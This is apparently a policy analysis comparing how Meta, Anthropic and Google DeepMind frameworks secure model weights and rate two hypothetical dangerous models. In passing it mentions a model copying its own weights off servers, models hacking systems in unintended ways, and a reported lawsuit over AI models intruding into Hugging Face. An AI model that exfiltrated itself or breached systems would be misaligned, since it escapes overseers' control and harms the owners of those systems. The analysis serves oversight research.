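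Meta's framework requires no independent check of weight security. The accord's outside auditor could provide one, but the accord doesn't clearly ask for it. The auditor assesses whether the internal controls work. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), those controls should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. "Cybersecurity" here seems to refer to what a model can do to others, not how well its developer guards the model.

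An auditor might still examine theft by the model itself, since a model that copied its own weights out of Meta's servers would almost certainly have accessed a system in an unintended way. The wording does not cover an employee who copies the weights onto a hard drive, unless a company decides to include theft under "areas like". According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the follow-up meeting in December, the participants had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor. They still have time to add weight security, which would be a fairly natural addition.

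At that meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Meta could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

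Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. That criticism is hard to dispute for weight security, since each company can decide whether its auditor examines it. Meta could make the promise more binding by writing an audit of its weight security into its framework, because SB 53 would then require Meta to comply.

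### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine, a lawsuit by California's Attorney General or a formal finding by the European Commission about the security of model weights. The lack of one is weak evidence that the companies are complying, because SB 53 is less than a year old, the Commission's powers are even newer, and a company might not have to tell California about a theft that injured nobody.

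The closest case is a private lawsuit. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, and that the plaintiffs cite SB 53 and California's computer fraud law. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, and the complaint is about what OpenAI's models did to another company's systems, not theft of the models.

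## Two hypothetical models under each company's rules

Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different names for their thresholds and security levels, so their frameworks are hard to compare clause by clause. Applying all three to the same two hypothetical models makes the comparison easier.

Model A gives people with a science degree enough help to make a known biological weapon that could kill thousands. No other model can do this. On the developer's own service, refusals and filters stop nearly all such requests. Anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the filters.

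Model B can do all the work of one of its developer's AI research teams, from choosing experiments to analysing the results, at about the same cost. The developer has just finished training it and hasn't started using it. It is no better than older models at biology or hacking.

### Model A: a known biological weapon

Under Meta's rules in May 2025, Model A's tier depended on how the company planned to release it. Model A would uniquely enable one of Meta's threat scenarios, in which small groups with low or moderate skills become able to carry out complex chemical and biological work. But in its table of tiers, Meta counted a model as critical only if it couldn't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context".

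If Meta planned to publish the weights, the refusals would be useless and Model A would be critical-risk. Meta would limit access to a few experts and protect the weights as far as feasible and practicable. It would also pause development until it found adequate mitigations or another barrier to the catastrophe, such as the difficulty of spreading the agent.

If Meta had planned to offer Model A only through its own products, the filters would have worked and the model could have stayed out of the critical tier. Strictly speaking, it wouldn't have fit either lower tier, because without its safeguards it would still have enabled a threat scenario. Meta would probably have called it moderate after mitigation, and security for a moderate model depended on the release strategy. Meta would still have had to pause development at first.

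Meta promised tighter security if it planned to release the weights publicly than if it planned to keep them private, even though the files on its servers are the same under both plans and a thief could do the same things with them.

At Anthropic, the release plan didn't affect whether a model reached CBRN-3, the lower weapons threshold. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with "full model access" to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. Filters on a hosted service therefore couldn't lower the result, and neither could a rival's equally dangerous model.

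Model A would have needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had activated that month for Claude Opus 4. Training could continue as long as a follow-up assessment showed the model was far enough below the next weapons threshold. Anthropic meant ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, but not employees with access to the weights or states that targeted the company.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had a threshold for models that significantly help people with few resources to cause mass casualties. Model A would reach that threshold, for which Google recommended RAND's SL2. RAND doesn't expect SL2 to stop crime syndicates or insiders. So in the same month, Anthropic's rules called for protecting Model A against organised crime, and Google's didn't. Google might have paused development if the available mitigations weren't enough, but it hadn't promised to.

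The release plan now has less influence on Meta's rating. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, Meta rates a model before applying safeguards, so Model A would be at least high-risk even on a hosted service. It is unclear whether it would be critical, because Meta counts theft towards that tier for biological weapons but didn't rate Muse Spark critical on those grounds. Model A is a stronger candidate for that rating than Muse Spark, since Meta never showed that Muse Spark would help anyone make a weapon.

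The answer would decide whether training could go on, since only a critical rating requires working safeguards before further development.

The release plan still determines how strong the safeguards have to be. For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who can only send requests. For an open release, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model, and it promises to train the model on dangerous skills to estimate its maximum capability. Model A's refusals would fail against retraining, so Meta could sell access to the model but couldn't release it openly.

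Anthropic must now give Model A protections at least as strong as those of May 2025, so the commitment covers criminal groups only to the extent that those protections did. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't require it to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the company's recent pause on releases, which doesn't by itself stop training, and during which the weights could still be stolen.

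Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raises the recommendation for Model A to Level 2+, which adds measures against theft. Google considers misuse of such a model by its own staff separately, and says its ordinary background checks and access restrictions already address that risk. It can continue training below Level 2+ if it judges its existing security adequate.

### Model B: an automated research team

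Model B's main ability is outside the two risk domains of Meta's 2025 framework. The model would be moderate risk, and Meta could publish its weights, unless that ability made it better at causing the harms on Meta's list.

Meta could have added a new domain, and had said it might need to, but the harm would have had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Faster AI research isn't a catastrophe in itself, and any harm it leads to may take years to appear.

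Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, Model B would clearly pass AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level remote researcher, so it would need ASL-3 security. Anthropic would also have to write a case explaining how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

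It's harder to say whether Model B would reach AI R&D-5, which required a dramatic acceleration of progress. A model reached this threshold if Anthropic observed or projected roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute in a single year, which is what two years of progress would produce at the 2018 to 2024 rate. Anthropic estimated that in that period, growth in computing power contributed a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms 2.8 and improvements after training 3. These multiply to about 35 a year, or roughly a thousand over two years (35 × 35).

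Replacing one team doesn't establish that Model B would produce a thousandfold increase. Anthropic could run many copies of it, but a limited supply of chips for their experiments might hold them back. If Anthropic did project a thousandfold increase, it would have to apply at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model.

Anthropic's policy allowed it to "deploy or store" a model if ASL-2 was enough, or if it had ASL-3 in place and the model was well below the next thresholds. A model at AI R&D-5 would meet neither condition, so on a strict reading Anthropic couldn't keep the weights. Anthropic probably didn't intend this gap, because its instructions for deleting weights dealt only with missing ASL-3 protections.

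In May 2025, Google DeepMind reserved SL4 for a model that could automate the whole process of AI research and development. Model B does the work of one team, which may be only part of that process. It would therefore need SL3 if it could speed up progress enough. Otherwise, neither level would apply.

Meta now has a category for Model B under loss of control. Meta tests a model on software and research tasks, and also looks for a substantial acceleration of AI progress. One sign of this is that models master new benchmarks within six months of publication, at least twice within 18 months in each of several fields. Meta wouldn't have to wait for that evidence, since results on the research tasks could be enough.

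If Meta concluded that Model B could make new capabilities appear faster than the company could test them, the model would be at least high-risk. Meta leaves the choice between high and critical to further analysis. Critical seems the better fit, because the danger would begin when Meta used the model to build others, before any release.

One of Meta's example criteria for accepting such a model is lenient. It would allow the model to misbehave in up to 50% of cases on a test of misalignment in agents. If this is the test whose results Meta later reported for the original Muse Spark, that model would have narrowly passed.

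Model B couldn't replace all of Anthropic's research staff, so it would meet the company's current threshold only if the rate of AI progress doubled. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this means the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Model B could therefore double the staff's output without meeting the threshold, if a shortage of chips kept the overall rate from doubling.

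Expected progress is enough, though, as it was for Anthropic's announcement in November. In an earlier prospectus amendment, which Zinner quotes, the company had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Even past the threshold, Anthropic's rules don't require any particular level of protection for Model B's weights.

Whether Model B qualifies for Google's Level 4 may depend on the meaning of "any". Google recommends that level for a model that can fully automate "the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at the company, at a similar cost. Model B qualifies if one team is enough, but not if "any" means every team. If it qualifies, Google would aim to isolate the weights and strengthen security at its data centres, among other measures.

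The lower threshold wouldn't cover Model B either, because it applies only after a model has accelerated AI development, and nobody has used Model B yet. So Google's text supports either its highest recommended level or none for this ability. Google says it may judge these thresholds partly from its own experience of speeding up research, which is sensible evidence but is available only once the model is in use.

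### The results side by side

In the last three columns, "yes" means the company intends its security to stop that kind of attacker, though it might fail. "No answer" means the framework doesn't settle the point. "Indirectly" refers to Anthropic's promise to match its 2025 protections.

| Rules | Tier or threshold | Security owed | Must development stop? | Criminal group | Insider | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
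| **Model A** | | | | | | |
| Meta, May 2025, hosted | No exact fit; probably moderate after mitigation | Depends on release strategy | Pause at first | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Meta, May 2025, open release | Critical | Access for a few experts; protection if feasible and practicable | Yes, until Meta identifies mitigations or finds another barrier | No answer | Implied by "exfiltration" | No answer |
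| Meta, now | At least high; no answer on critical | Heightened access controls | Only if critical, until safeguards work | No answer | Yes, in general terms | No answer |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | Only if ASL-3 isn't ready | Yes | Only those without access to the weights | Only untargeted attacks |
| Anthropic, now | Lower weapons threshold | At least as strong as in May 2025 | No | Indirectly | Indirectly, with the same limit | Indirectly, with the same limit |
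| Google, May 2025 | Weapons CCL | SL2 | A hold is one option | No | No | No |
| Google, now | Weapons CCL | Level 2+, or other security it judges adequate | Implied if security is inadequate | Measures to address them | Measures to address them | No |
| **Model B** | | | | | | |
| Meta, May 2025 | None for this ability | Depends on release strategy | No | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Meta, now | At least high if it could outpace testing; no answer on critical | Heightened access controls | Only if critical, until safeguards work | No answer | Yes, in general terms | No answer |
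| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI R&D-4; AI R&D-5 if progress accelerates enough | ASL-3; at least ASL-4 | If ASL-3 isn't ready; no procedure for missing ASL-4 | Yes | Only those without access; no answer for ASL-4 | Only at ASL-4 |
| Anthropic, now | Only if progress doubles | Security research and searched logs | Only in certain competitive situations | No answer | Logs searched for them | Research only |
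| Google, May 2025 | Acceleration or full automation, if either applies | SL3 or SL4 | A hold is one option | Yes | Yes | Only at SL4 |
| Google, now | Automation, if one team is enough | Level 4, or other security it judges adequate | Implied if security is inadequate | Yes | Yes | Yes, except top-priority operations |

Meta has added a tier for Model B, while Anthropic has dropped its commitment to a fixed security standard for it. For Model A, none of the three companies claimed on either date that it could stop a state that set out to steal the weights.

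### How outside assessors compare the companies

METR's analysis is the easiest to compare with the table because METR sorted quotations from the companies' frameworks under nine headings. It examined the wording but gave no scores and did not test any company's security.

The December 2025 edition of METR's report is consistent with the table on Model B. In it, METR named automated AI research as one of the three most common threats in the frameworks. Six of the twelve companies listed it, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Meta did not.

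METR's counts of companies with conditions for halting development don't show most of the differences in the table. METR counted seven such companies in March 2025 and eight in December, after adding NVIDIA. Both counts included Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although Anthropic had promised to pause training in defined circumstances and Google had mentioned a hold only as a possibility. Both counts predate the 2026 rewrites.

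Whether an element is present can be a close call. In March, METR left Meta off its list of companies that specify when or how often they evaluate models. It added Meta in December, although Meta's change log shows no revision between those dates. METR's heading covers timing as well as frequency, which may explain why Stelling and colleagues gave Meta no credit for frequency alone.

Stelling and colleagues also graded wording, but in percentages. They gave Meta 75% for setting security requirements by tier and 10% for describing the measures. These scores match Meta's rows for May 2025, where the tiers are definite but the protections are vague. The 75% is generous for Model A, since Meta could avoid the strictest requirement by choosing a hosted release.

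The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index gives letter grades for broader categories. Meta's D- for information sharing is consistent with the frequent "no answer" entries in its rows, but it doesn't measure how well Meta guards its weights compared with Anthropic or Google.
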